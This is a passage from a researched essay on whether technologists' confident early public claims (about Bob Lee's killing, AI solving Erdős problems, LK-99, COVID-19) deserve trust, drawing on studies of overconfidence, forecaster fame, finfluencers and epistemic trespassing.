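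eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an earlier post in which the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote, more carefully, that the ten problems were "listed as open". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which sounds the same but is a much stronger claim. People who built on Shields's guess about Lee had also dropped its caveats.

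Weil could have considered how plausible each explanation was before he saw the solutions. A model would return ten solutions whether it had solved ten old problems itself or found the answers in the literature, so judging between the two depended heavily on which was more plausible beforehand. In October 2025 that was the literature search, and Weil could have messaged Bloom to find out for certain.

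Some critics then read too much into the mistake. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Finding ten papers that a specialist had missed shows that the model is good at searching, but it is little evidence of whether the model, or its successor, can prove anything new.

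Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Weil's optimism about AI and mathematics therefore held up much better than his report. Readers were right to dismiss the report, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI was far from solving such problems.

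### The LK-99 superconductor

In July 2023 a team in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure, meaning it carried electricity without resistance. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so this would have been a major discovery. Attempts to reproduce the result soon showed that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

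This case is unusually easy to examine because people put probabilities on the claim before they knew the answer. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 417 forecasters gave a 10% chance to the question *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023). Probabilities on the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023). An earlier post on the same blog, *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, notes that the Metaculus question covered only the first replication attempt, while two markets with higher figures covered any attempt. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between such figures.

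The blog's podcast, SSC Podcast (2023), argues that the markets were too hopeful because they followed media excitement, while the smartest physicists its author knew were all very sceptical. Those physicists are a small and personal sample. *Mantic Monday* suggests that well-informed bettors didn't stake enough money to outweigh people who wanted to bet on something exciting. This resembles the overreaction to weak signals in other betting markets.

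A lot can depend on one person's interpretation. After a researcher published a computer simulation of LK-99, a commentator known as Andercot presented the result as very unlikely unless the material really was a superconductor. *My current LK99 questions* describes a large jump in the prediction markets immediately afterwards, followed by a crash. It also gives a rival view, that one could probably find a similar calculation for anything with odd magnetic or electrical properties.

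Suppose a trader gave LK-99 a 20% chance of being a superconductor before the simulation. She should have moved to 71% if the result was ten times as likely for a superconductor as for a material that wasn't one, but stayed at 20% if it was equally likely for both. Most traders could not judge which was the case and had to rely on somebody's summary.

Still, even the highest market odds never rose far above 50%. Anyone who announced that summer that the superconductor was real was claiming to know much more than the traders did. The investor Paul Graham was among those who looked at the markets, an easy habit that would help other commentators notice when they are unusually sure.

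### The first months of COVID-19

The investor and entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan posted predictions about the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, before the large outbreaks in Europe and the United States. Cenedella (2022), an admirer, later called them remarkable. In February the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put a "No Handshakes" notice on its front entrance and got some heckling for it, according to the Daily Herald's *Tech companies can track your panicky coronavirus searches*. The news site Vox published an article about people in Silicon Valley who had stopped shaking hands. The Spectator's *Dispatches from the Nerd-Hack war* calls the article "rather snide" and notes that Srinivasan answered with a detailed critique.

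The precautions looked silly because cases were still rare outside China, but a low count is poor reassurance when a disease is spreading. If cases double every three days, 100 become more than 100,000 in a month. The notice also took the firm almost no money or effort, so it would have been sensible even if a serious American outbreak had been fairly unlikely. It is therefore only weak evidence that anyone at the firm was good at forecasting.

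The Daily Herald article includes speculation about whether technology companies had learned something from their data on users. It mentions that Amazon was one of the first companies to withdraw from a large trade show in Barcelona, but ordinary caution would explain the withdrawal just as well.

Musk had more information than Srinivasan because he made his forecast of close to zero new cases seven weeks later. He based it on "current trends" and wrote that the same would happen in the US "too". He was probably thinking of China, where reported new cases had fallen to very low levels. But China had imposed severe lockdowns first, and American cases were still rising fast. The disease killed just under 2,250 people in the US on one Wednesday at the end of April, according to Digital Trends.

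BuzzFeed News reports that Musk made the forecast while answering followers' questions, after hours of discussing whether his companies should build ventilators. Building them was worth considering only if the forecast might be wrong, so he seems to have been more careful in deciding what to do than in making public predictions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks a listener could have known in February, at least in part, whom to believe. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, he writes that the pandemic increased his faith in his ability to recognize individuals with good judgement who have thought carefully about a problem, whether they are epidemiologists or technologists. He regrets not doing more of this in January and February. But he wrote that after learning who had been right. Trusting technologists as a group would not have worked, since Srinivasan and Musk, both prominent technologists,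 took opposite positions.

### Who corrected the record?

| Claim | Time until clearly contradicted | What the speaker did |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's implied claim about Lee's killer | About a week | Did not respond to news of the arrest on Twitter, according to The Daily Beast |
| Sacks's bet about Lee's killer | About a week | Defended it on his podcast as a logical guess |
| Maguire's accusation | One day | Deleted the post, according to The National |
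| Weil's announcement | Days at most | Deleted the post |
| Musk's COVID-19 forecast | Six weeks at most | Was posting "FREE AMERICA NOW" against lockdowns in late April, according to The Independent |

After the arrest, Sacks pointed out that he had begun by saying nobody knew what had happened. That is a fair defence against the charge that he stated a guess as fact, but it doesn't justify ten-to-one odds. Someone who loses a bet at those odds should usually ask why he offered them. One of his co-hosts did something like this on the same programme, saying he was so attached to the story of San Francisco's decline that he had not even considered that Lee might have known his killer. Bloomberg reports that very few of the people who had spread the false story publicly retracted it.

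The clearest admission came in the Erdős case, where the researchers acknowledged their mistake, according to The Decoder. Weil had made a specific claim, and Bloom, who ran the website, could say exactly what was wrong with it. In his post about Lee, Musk made no statement about the killer that he could later withdraw. A vague accusation can mislead as many people as a precise one, but it is easier to leave uncorrected. The commitment effect may also have made it harder for people with long-held views about crime to reconsider after the arrest.

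Deleting a false accusation stops some people from seeing it, but it doesn't tell those who already have that it was wrong. Deletion also makes a forecaster's record harder to score, because anyone who compiles it from the posts still online will miss the ones that were removed. After the Republican defeat in the November 2026 elections, Musk deleted posts urging people to vote for the party, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Deletes Smug Election Posts After They Backfire*. Those posts were appeals rather than forecasts, so he had no factual error to hide.

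### How often do first reports stand?

First reports from officials can be wrong too. On the day of the Brown University shooting, President Trump posted that the suspect was in custody, then about 20 minutes later that he was not. Sherman and Jacobson (2025), in *Trump's posts on Brown shooting, Reiner killing highlight a rush to post*, note that people at the university were sheltering in place at the time and looking for safety guidance. Trump attributed the error to the university's police, who were presumably much closer to the events than most commentators' sources are.

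The same article describes a different attack, after which the FBI director, Kash Patel, announced that the evidence showed an ideological motive. Other evidence later supported this, but experts told the reporters that releasing raw evidence so soon is still risky. Officials who release unconfirmed or inaccurate information can give a defence lawyer grounds for reasonable doubt, or harm an innocent person, as happened to Richard Jewell, an early suspect in the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing.

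These examples don't show how often such judgements are wrong. Suppose prominent people make 1,000 quick judgements about the news and 950 are right. If journalists cover 20 of the 50 errors and only five of the successes, 80% of the judgements they cover will be wrong, although the error rate for all 1,000 is 5%.

Stories of foresight have the opposite bias. Panamá América's *Apocalípticos expertos de Silicon Valley se reivindican* describes how the date someone started preparing for the coronavirus became a mark of status in Silicon Valley. People who prepared for earlier outbreaks that came to nothing had no such reason to mention it. Combining the famous mistakes with the famous successes would not cancel the biases, because nobody knows how large either is.

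A fair test would choose the statements before anyone knew the outcomes. A researcher could list 50 prominent technologists, record everything they posted within a day of a crime about who was responsible, and check each claim once the courts had ruled. The forecasting questions about LK-99 are closer to such a test than a list of famous blunders, because people wrote them and gave probabilities before the answer was known. They are still not a random sample, because people tend to write questions about exciting, uncertain claims.

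The researcher would also need to report different kinds of claim separately. "Police have arrested a man" and "the killer was probably a stranger" are both first reports, but the first is usually based on someone having seen the arrest. A person making the second claim may have only the base rate to go on, and in Lee's case the base rate made a stranger less likely than someone he knew.

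## Why do confident early voices gain a following, and does prominence go with accuracy?

Listeners tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, and they do not always think less of a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. Prominence is a poor guide to accuracy, at least among the groups whose forecasts researchers have scored. Political experts who were in demand were more overconfident than obscure ones, and on a stock-tip website, people who gave good advice had fewer followers than those who gave bad advice.

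### Confidence as a sign of competence

A listener who cannot check a claim can still judge it by how sure the speaker seems, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is sensible when speakers are honest and know how much they know. Suppose one engineer is 90% sure that a supplier caused an outage, and another is 60% sure that the software did. If both are well calibrated, the listener should side with the first. The heuristic fails if the first engineer is 90% sure regardless of the evidence.

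*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reviews research showing that people often treat the overconfident as though they really were competent. According to a 2012 study by Cameron Anderson and others, overconfident people speak first, dominate the conversation and show little deference. Speaking early may therefore help make a person look competent.

In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers tried to sell their advice. Their overconfidence helped them sell it, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete with other advisers.

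### When the confident speaker is wrong

Tenney and colleagues tested what happens when listeners learn how well a confident person has done. They recruited 444 people online for a task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Each participant would share a score with a partner and could choose between two men, one confident and one cautious, who had both done a practice round.

Half the participants read what the two men said about the practice round. The confident man said he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious man said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which neither man mentioned his performance. The confident man stretched his arms across the chairs beside him and spoke firmly, while the cautious man looked down and spoke timidly. Participants made a choice, learned that both men had scored below average,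 and chose again.

| How the men showed their confidence | Chose the confident man at first | Chose him after learning both scores |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| In posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

The confident man in the video fell from an average partner rating of 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale. The cautious man's rating also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45, so the confident man was still rated higher. A repeat with 201 people and a harder task gave much the same result.

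Tenney and colleagues think the difference comes from plausible deniability. People who show confidence only through their posture have made no explicit claim that a score could refute, unlike people who say they beat the vast majority. People did penalize a confident manner in a later experiment that clearly tied it to a claim about performance. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In some, eyewitnesses and job applicants who had stated their confidence in words lost credibility when they were wrong. In others, people who had shown confidence mainly through their manner kept their status in a group.

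It should be fairly easy to hold technologists accountable for a forecast that names a date, since they have put the claim in words and others can check it once the date passes. It was harder to hold Musk accountable for his question about repeat offenders after Bob Lee's death because, like the confident man in the video, he had only implied what he thought.

The penalty is probably smaller outside the laboratory. Every participant saw the scores within minutes, but many people who see a confident post will never see the correction. Followers may also care more about the company's products than about the founder's accuracy, or may find the posts entertaining.

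### Do audiences dislike doubt?

Speakers may be able to express uncertainty without losing their audience. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then made their own forecasts. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose one who expressed uncertainty over one who claimed to be certain.

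The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser qualified the advice with "probably". Perhaps "probably" sounds more hesitant than "a 70% chance", which suggests that the adviser did some work to reach it.

In later research by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people decided whether to use an adviser's numerical forecast or their own. In all but one study, they favoured the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

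These findings can be reconciled with Radzevick and Moore's evidence that people favour overconfident advisers, because an adviser can state some uncertainty and still be overconfident. Someone who says 90% when the evidence supports only 60% has admitted a chance of being wrong, but still sounds better informed than an honest rival who says 60%. Listeners who accept some doubt may still prefer the adviser who seems less doubtful. An executive therefore probably loses little by saying "I think there is a 70% chance" in a firm voice, but may lose listeners to someone who exaggerates.

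### Famous political experts

The best-known evidence on fame comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts thought 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

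In *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, Menand quotes the finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues far from the limelight. Part of the reason may be how experts think. Those who tended to weigh one consideration against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28).

These relationships are modest. If this style of thinking were the only link between fame and overconfidence, the two would correlate at about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28). Many well-known experts would then be better calibrated than many obscure ones, and a listener could infer little about an expert's calibration from fame alone.

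The causation could run in either direction. Tetlock suggests that journalists may find overconfident experts more quotable, and that overconfident experts may seek more attention. He calls experts who explain events with one big idea hedgehogs. According to *The problem with punditry*, a Jerusalem Post opinion article about his data, the media like hedgehogs' ability to keep adding reasons why they are right, but hedgehogs are slow to concede a point to the other side. If Gaertig and Simmons are right that audiences tolerate doubt, journalists may be choosing bolder guests than their audiences require.

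Academic prestige did not predict accuracy in a later study either. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological prompts would affect people's effort on a task. The experts as a group forecast the size of the effects better than the others, but those with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than their colleagues. The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones, so a listener would have done better to average many experts' forecasts than to rely on the most eminent expert.

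### Rewarding one spectacular success

Some people become famous for predicting something that almost nobody else expected. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to a single striking signal will predict them often and sometimes be right. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists in a survey who correctly predicted high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd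 and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

To see how the selection works, suppose 100 forecasters judge new products, one in 20 of which becomes a big hit. Eighty of them are careful and rarely predict a hit, while the other 20 are bold and often do.

| | Careful forecasters | Bold forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of recognizing a hit | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of calling an ordinary product a hit | 1% | 40% |
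| Share of all their judgements that are right | 95% | 60% |
| Share of their predicted hits that are right | 34% | 6% |
| Number expected to have predicted one particular hit | 8 | 10 |
| Number expected to have predicted two particular hits | 0.8 | 5 |

When a product becomes a hit, a journalist looks for people who predicted it and finds 18 apparent visionaries. More than half of them, 10, are bold forecasters, who make up the least accurate fifth of all the forecasters. Looking for people with more successes raises the bold share further, to 86% of those who predicted two hits and 97% of those who predicted three.

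The journalist mistakenly counts only successes, and someone who called every product a hit would never miss one. Over 100 products, a bold forecaster wrongly predicts about 38 hits and a careful forecaster about one, so the difference would quickly show in a complete record.

Similarly, in the Wall Street Journal data, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts differed from the outcome by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. He is only one person, but according to WNYC Studios, among the political experts Tetlock studied, hedgehogs made more than their share of the spectacular correct predictions and were still less accurate overall.

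Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all", but that depends on who makes them. In the example, bold forecasters are five times as likely as careful ones to recognize a hit, so success points to boldness. In a field where a few people really can recognize hits, some of the correct calls will come from them. Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians is an impressive success, but a listener can't learn much about his judgement from it without knowing how many other bold forecasts he had made.

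### Financial influencers and their followers

Social media lets researchers compare popularity with accuracy for thousands of people. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a site where users share investment ideas. They estimated what an investor would have earned by following each person's advice, after adjusting for the risk of the shares.

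The paper classed 28% of these people as skilled. Their advice earned up to 2.6% a month on average by this measure. It classed another 17% as having no skill and 55% as "antiskilled", meaning that their advice reliably lost money, averaging 2.3% a month. Skilled people had fewer followers than either of the other groups.

The antiskilled, whose advice was reliably worse than guessing, tended to recommend shares that had just risen or that other users were already excited about. They and the unskilled posted most when prices were near a peak, so followers who took their advice bought just before a fall. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* found that popularity seemed to depend mostly on frequent, entertaining posts, and that skilled people posted less.

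The skilled users often went against recent news and the mood of other users, but they mostly took fairly neutral positions and only occasionally expressed strong opinions. This can be reconciled with Denrell and Fang's finding that people who defied the consensus did badly, because the bold economists were probably overreacting, while the skilled users were resisting other people's overreactions.

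The percentages depend on a statistical model. A person's measured returns combine skill and luck, and Kakhbod and colleagues separated the two by assuming that luck follows a bell curve. To check whether skill lasted, they fitted the model to the first year of data and to the whole period, and compared the results. Some agreement was inevitable, since the whole period includes the first year. Their finding that skilled people have fewer followers is more secure, because it also held in data they had not used to estimate skill.

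The results might be better where someone screens the contributors. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a study of Seeking Alpha, a site that selects its authors, in which 56% correctly predicted stock returns. They think the study's method can misclassify many people, so the comparison is rough. Technology founders have also been screened in a sense, since they have built well-known companies, but investors and customers judged those companies, not the founders' forecasts about other things.

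### Promotion and luck

Selection for boldness may begin long before a leader becomes famous. Ben-David and colleagues describe a theory by Goel and Thakor (2008) in which overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while other managers end up in the middle.

Suppose a company has 1,000 managers of equal ability. The 800 cautious ones choose safe projects that each earn $5 million. The 200 overconfident ones choose projects with a 20% chance of earning $100 million and an 80% chance of losing $20 million. The risky projects earn less on average, $4 million, but about 40 of them succeed. If the company promotes only managers whose projects earned $100 million, everyone it promotes will be overconfident.

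Ben-David and colleagues also mention a model by Bernardo and Welch (2001), which uses a similar evolutionary argument to explain why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs.

The finance chiefs' narrow ranges for the stock market fit the theory but do not test it. If most people give narrow ranges, finance chiefs will too, however their companies chose them. A test would ask junior managers the same questions and follow their careers. If the theory is right, those who later reach the top and those who lose their jobs should both be more overconfident than those who stay in the middle. This would not show whether overconfident chief executives are bad for their companies, since the research links them to more patents as well as worse acquisitions.

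### Competing to be noticed

Even well-calibrated people may exaggerate if only the winner of a contest gets the reward. LeCompte, who summarizes investment research for the website CXO Advisory, describes a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters compete. The model predicts they will state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 65% while the others say 60% will win whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 60%, while her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0025. The others then have a reason to go above 65%. If nine of them reach 100%, the tenth can win 40% of the time by giving any lower figure.

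Denrell chose the economists in the Wall Street Journal survey partly because they had no incentive to be optimistic. But they were ranked against one another, so some may have made extreme forecasts to stand out rather than because they overreacted to the evidence. This is a possible weakness in his use of the survey.

A race to be first can also reduce accuracy. Suppose two commentators are following the service outage from earlier sections. Each could name a culprit after one report and have a 60% chance of being right, or wait until one side leads by four reports and have an 84% chance. The first to speak gains 100 followers if right and loses 20 if wrong, and the second gains none.

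If both commentators wait, each has an even chance of being first and gains about 40 followers on average. But either could gain 52 by speaking after the first report while the other waits. This incentive can lead both to speak early even if neither is overconfident. Each then gains only 26 followers, and the public gets a claim with a 60% chance of being right instead of 84%.

A larger penalty for error would reduce the incentive to rush. If a wrong answer lost a commentator more than about 56 followers, neither commentator would gain by rushing while the other waited. But even with a loss of 100, each would still do better to rush if she expected the other to. Careful commentary would therefore depend on each commentator trusting the other to wait, as well as on an audience that remembers mistakes.

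### Luck or foresight?

Denrell's data were economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in a newspaper survey, so his view of entrepreneurs rests on analogy. A successful founder's defenders can object that these economists are a poor comparison, because founders risk money and years of work on their predictions and some may recognize opportunities that other people miss. Denrell does not think such insight explains most big successes. He argues that results vary so much among start-ups that unskilled people sometimes become rich, whereas in a steadier industry such as retail, only very good managers do well.

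A founder can become rich without being right very often, and so can be a poor guide to which product will succeed next. In the product example, only 6% of the products that bold forecasters predict will be hits succeed. If each hit returned 30 times the money invested and every other product returned nothing, an investor who backed every product a bold forecaster picked would get back nearly twice her money. Backing every product on the market would return 1.5 times her money, so most of her return would come from the market rather than the forecasts.

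Now suppose a founder has real foresight. She recognizes half of all hits, as the bold forecasters do, but wrongly predicts a hit for only 1% of ordinary products. Her successes look the same as theirs, so her record on ordinary products is what distinguishes her. Over ten of them, she has about a 90% chance of making no false prediction, compared with 0.6% for a bold forecaster.

That record would still not distinguish her from a careful forecaster, who also makes few false predictions. Only recognizing more hits could do that, and she would be five times as likely as a careful forecaster to recognize each one. Since only one product in 20 is a hit, recognizing several could take most of a career.

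A second successful company is weaker evidence than it appears, because one success makes the next one easier. Denrell points out that a firm with a lucky year starts the following year with an advantage. A famous founder can also raise money and hire good people more easily than an unknown one. Her forecasts about things she does not control would be a better test, especially those made after she became famous.

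Researchers would also need to include founders who were just as bold but failed. They could ask both groups for probabilities on the same questions about the future of their industry, set a deadline for each question, and score the answers several years later. If the successful founders did no better than the failed ones, luck would be the more likely explanation for their different fortunes. If they did clearly better, and kept doing so in later years, that would be good evidence of foresight. Todd's comparison of AI forecasts is a small step towards such a test, but it has no group of failed founders.

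## Does a bad public call say anything about a person's technical or strategic judgement?

One bad public call is weak evidence about how well a person judges engineering problems. It is somewhat better evidence about how well they judge questions like the one they got wrong, including many strategic questions, where facts are scarce and the answer isn't known until much later. How far the evidence generalizes depends partly on whether people who are overconfident about one subject also tend to be overconfident about others, which researchers dispute.

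### Is overconfidence a trait?

If overconfidence is a trait, people who overrate themselves at one task should tend to do so at others, and still do so months later. In one test, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task they estimated their own score, the average score and how widely everyone's scores varied. The same researchers had 135 American football fans predict games in two successive weeks.

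| Form of overconfidence | Average correlation between the three tasks | Correlation between the two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.12 is almost useless for predicting what one person will do. If overestimation on each task follows a bell curve, someone who overestimates herself more than the typical person on one task has about a 54% chance of doing so on another. For comparison, measures of personality traits such as extraversion correlate at above 0.9 over a week.

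Overprecision looks more like a trait, but the researchers measured it in an unusual way. They compared the spread of scores each person expected with the actual spread, which was the same for everybody. The high correlation therefore shows only that people who expected a narrow spread on one task also expected one on the next. That could be little more than a habit in how they fill in forms.

To check, the researchers had 242 people estimate their scores at recognizing blurred images and then express their certainty in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar and a 90% range. The answers barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with consistent beliefs and equally noisy answers. A person who bets heavily on her estimate may still give a wide range for it, so there may be no single answer to how sure she is.

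Luck also weakens the correlations. The baseball fans scored no better than chance, and these nearly random scores account for about half of the variation in how much the fans overestimated themselves. Other researchers have therefore used tasks in which skill hardly matters. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) had people guess what was in almost unrecognizable images. Overconfidence on this task was more stable over time than overconfidence on tests of reasoning or numeracy. People who were more overconfident on it were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to claim knowledge they did not have.

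Two research teams with opposing views then agreed on a set of tests before collecting any data. They gave 942 American adults tasks on which performance was apparently random. Their paper, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, found robust links between people's confidence on different tasks and concluded that overconfidence might be a trait. The researchers who found the weak correlations, some of whom took part in this collaboration, object that the study measured confidence in much the same way throughout, which can make people look more consistent than they are.

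In another paper called *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) accept that single measures tend to correlate only modestly. But when they analysed many measures together, they found a stable "core overconfidence" that all three forms share. The two sets of results are compatible because averaging reduces the effect of luck. If any two tasks correlate at 0.12, a person's average over 30 tasks should correlate at about 0.80 with their average over another 30. A listener could therefore learn a good deal about a founder's general overconfidence from dozens of scored statements on varied subjects, but hardly anything from one.

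The finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own projects. This also suggests that some overconfidence carries over, although both questions were financial and asked for ranges. Confidence may also affect how people act. *The problem with confidence* describes earlier research in which more confident people tended to be more decisive. The more decisive people were not more accurate, and they caused more damage in a simulated fire and more deaths in a medical scenario.

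Even if overconfidence is a stable trait, an overconfident person can still have good judgement. A founder can be too sure of everything and still know more about rockets than almost anyone.

### Where experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions quickly. They set out to debate when to trust an expert's intuition and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as a kind of recognition, in which something about a situation brings a familiar pattern to mind.

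Reliable quick judgement requires a subject with regular patterns that connect clues to outcomes, and a person who has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it. They could not at first explain how, but they had seen many sick babies and learned what happened to them. A stockbroker may have just as much practice but has few reliable patterns to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

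Patterns can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but can still learn which bets are favourable. The table applies the two conditions to five judgements that a technology executive might make.

| Question | Are there regular patterns? | Does she get quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this part pass its engineering test? | Yes, if the design resembles earlier ones | Yes, often within days |
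| When will the product be ready? | Some, since projects tend to slip for similar reasons | No, it takes months or years, and the product may change meanwhile |
| Will this market strategy work? | A few, but rivals respond and conditions change | No, it is slow and hard to separate from luck |
| Who committed this crime? | Some, such as how often killers know their victims | Hardly any, because she investigates no crimes |
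| How will this epidemic develop? | Some, such as exponential growth early on | Hardly any, because major epidemics are rare |

An executive who has run hundreds of engineering tests may judge them very well but be no better than anyone else at guessing who committed a crime, because she has had no similar practice with crimes. A wrong guess about a crime is therefore poor evidence against her engineering judgement, and her engineering record is no reason to believe her guess.

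Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with figures such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their skill ends, partly because confidence depends more on how well the available information fits together than on its quality. They can therefore feel as sure of a simple, coherent story about a killing as they do of a familiar test result.

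Strategy is a harder case. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that entering a market, buying a company and investing in research are not highly predictable but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then examine them. Kahneman was warier, saying that an executive might feel sure a product has promise without considering that a rival could already be ahead in developing it.

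That mistake resembles the ones people make when commenting on the news, because in both cases they overlook what they have not been told and go uncorrected for a long time. A rash comment about a crime therefore gives an investor more reason to doubt the speaker's strategic judgement than her technical judgement. It is still a weak reason, since executives usually choose a strategy far more carefully than they comment on the news.

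People can misjudge their own limits even when they get good feedback. Chess gives players about as much feedback as any activity does. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of almost 19 years' experience, and they put their ability an average of 89 rating points above their official ratings. By the usual rating formula, a player who was 89 points stronger than an opponent would take about 63% of the points in a match between them. Some of the players surveyed may have been improving faster than their ratings showed.

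Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refused to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein think this may be partly because overconfidence put these experts at personal risk. A founder who trained as an engineer may lose the habit once she is famous, because a wrong post about an epidemic is unlikely to harm her as much as a collapsed bridge would harm its designer.

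### Judging outside one's field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he said, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2018) calls this "epistemic trespassing", which means that someone competent in one field passes judgement in another where they lack that competence.

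Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who realizes she lacks either has reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence. She might say that the field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks people can rarely justify any of these claims. An outsider usually knows too little about a field to dismiss it, and if her evidence settled the question, the specialists would probably not still be arguing.

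The claim that skills carry over is the most tempting one for a successful technologist. Experiments suggest that they do so more easily between similar tasks than between very different ones. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target after some of them had learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again. But in another, people who had solved a medical puzzle failed to solve a military one with the same underlying structure. In a third study, historians who specialized in other areas of history interpreted documents from the American Revolution better than high-school students did, but specialists in American history did best.

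The technologists who worried early about COVID-19 can be partly defended. Their understanding of exponential growth probably did apply to the virus, since such growth works the same way in infections as in a company's user numbers. But they could not have used it to work out how deadly the disease was or which precautions worked. For that, they needed evidence that epidemiologists and doctors had.

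Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about subjects outside their fields, not to their investigating those subjects. He thinks many important questions cross the boundaries between fields, so people should tackle them with specialists who can test their answers. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who strays outside her field in court does not avoid the problem just by saying that she is not speaking as an expert. The same could be true of a famous founder who begins "I'm no epidemiologist, but", if her audience believes her because she is famous.

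### When outsiders are right

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair, since a profession could claim authority over a subject that its members don't understand well either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help here because they apply to specialists too. For instance, experienced political experts made long-range forecasts no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, so an outsider loses little accuracy by disagreeing with such a forecast.

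Other critics think Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross boundaries. In one example, a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because she knows the patient could not get the nutrition needed for recovery. She is not an expert on cancer, but her field overlaps with the other doctor's, and she knows something the cancer specialist had not considered. A founder is in a similar position when she overrules her marketing director because she knows the product cannot do what the campaign promises.

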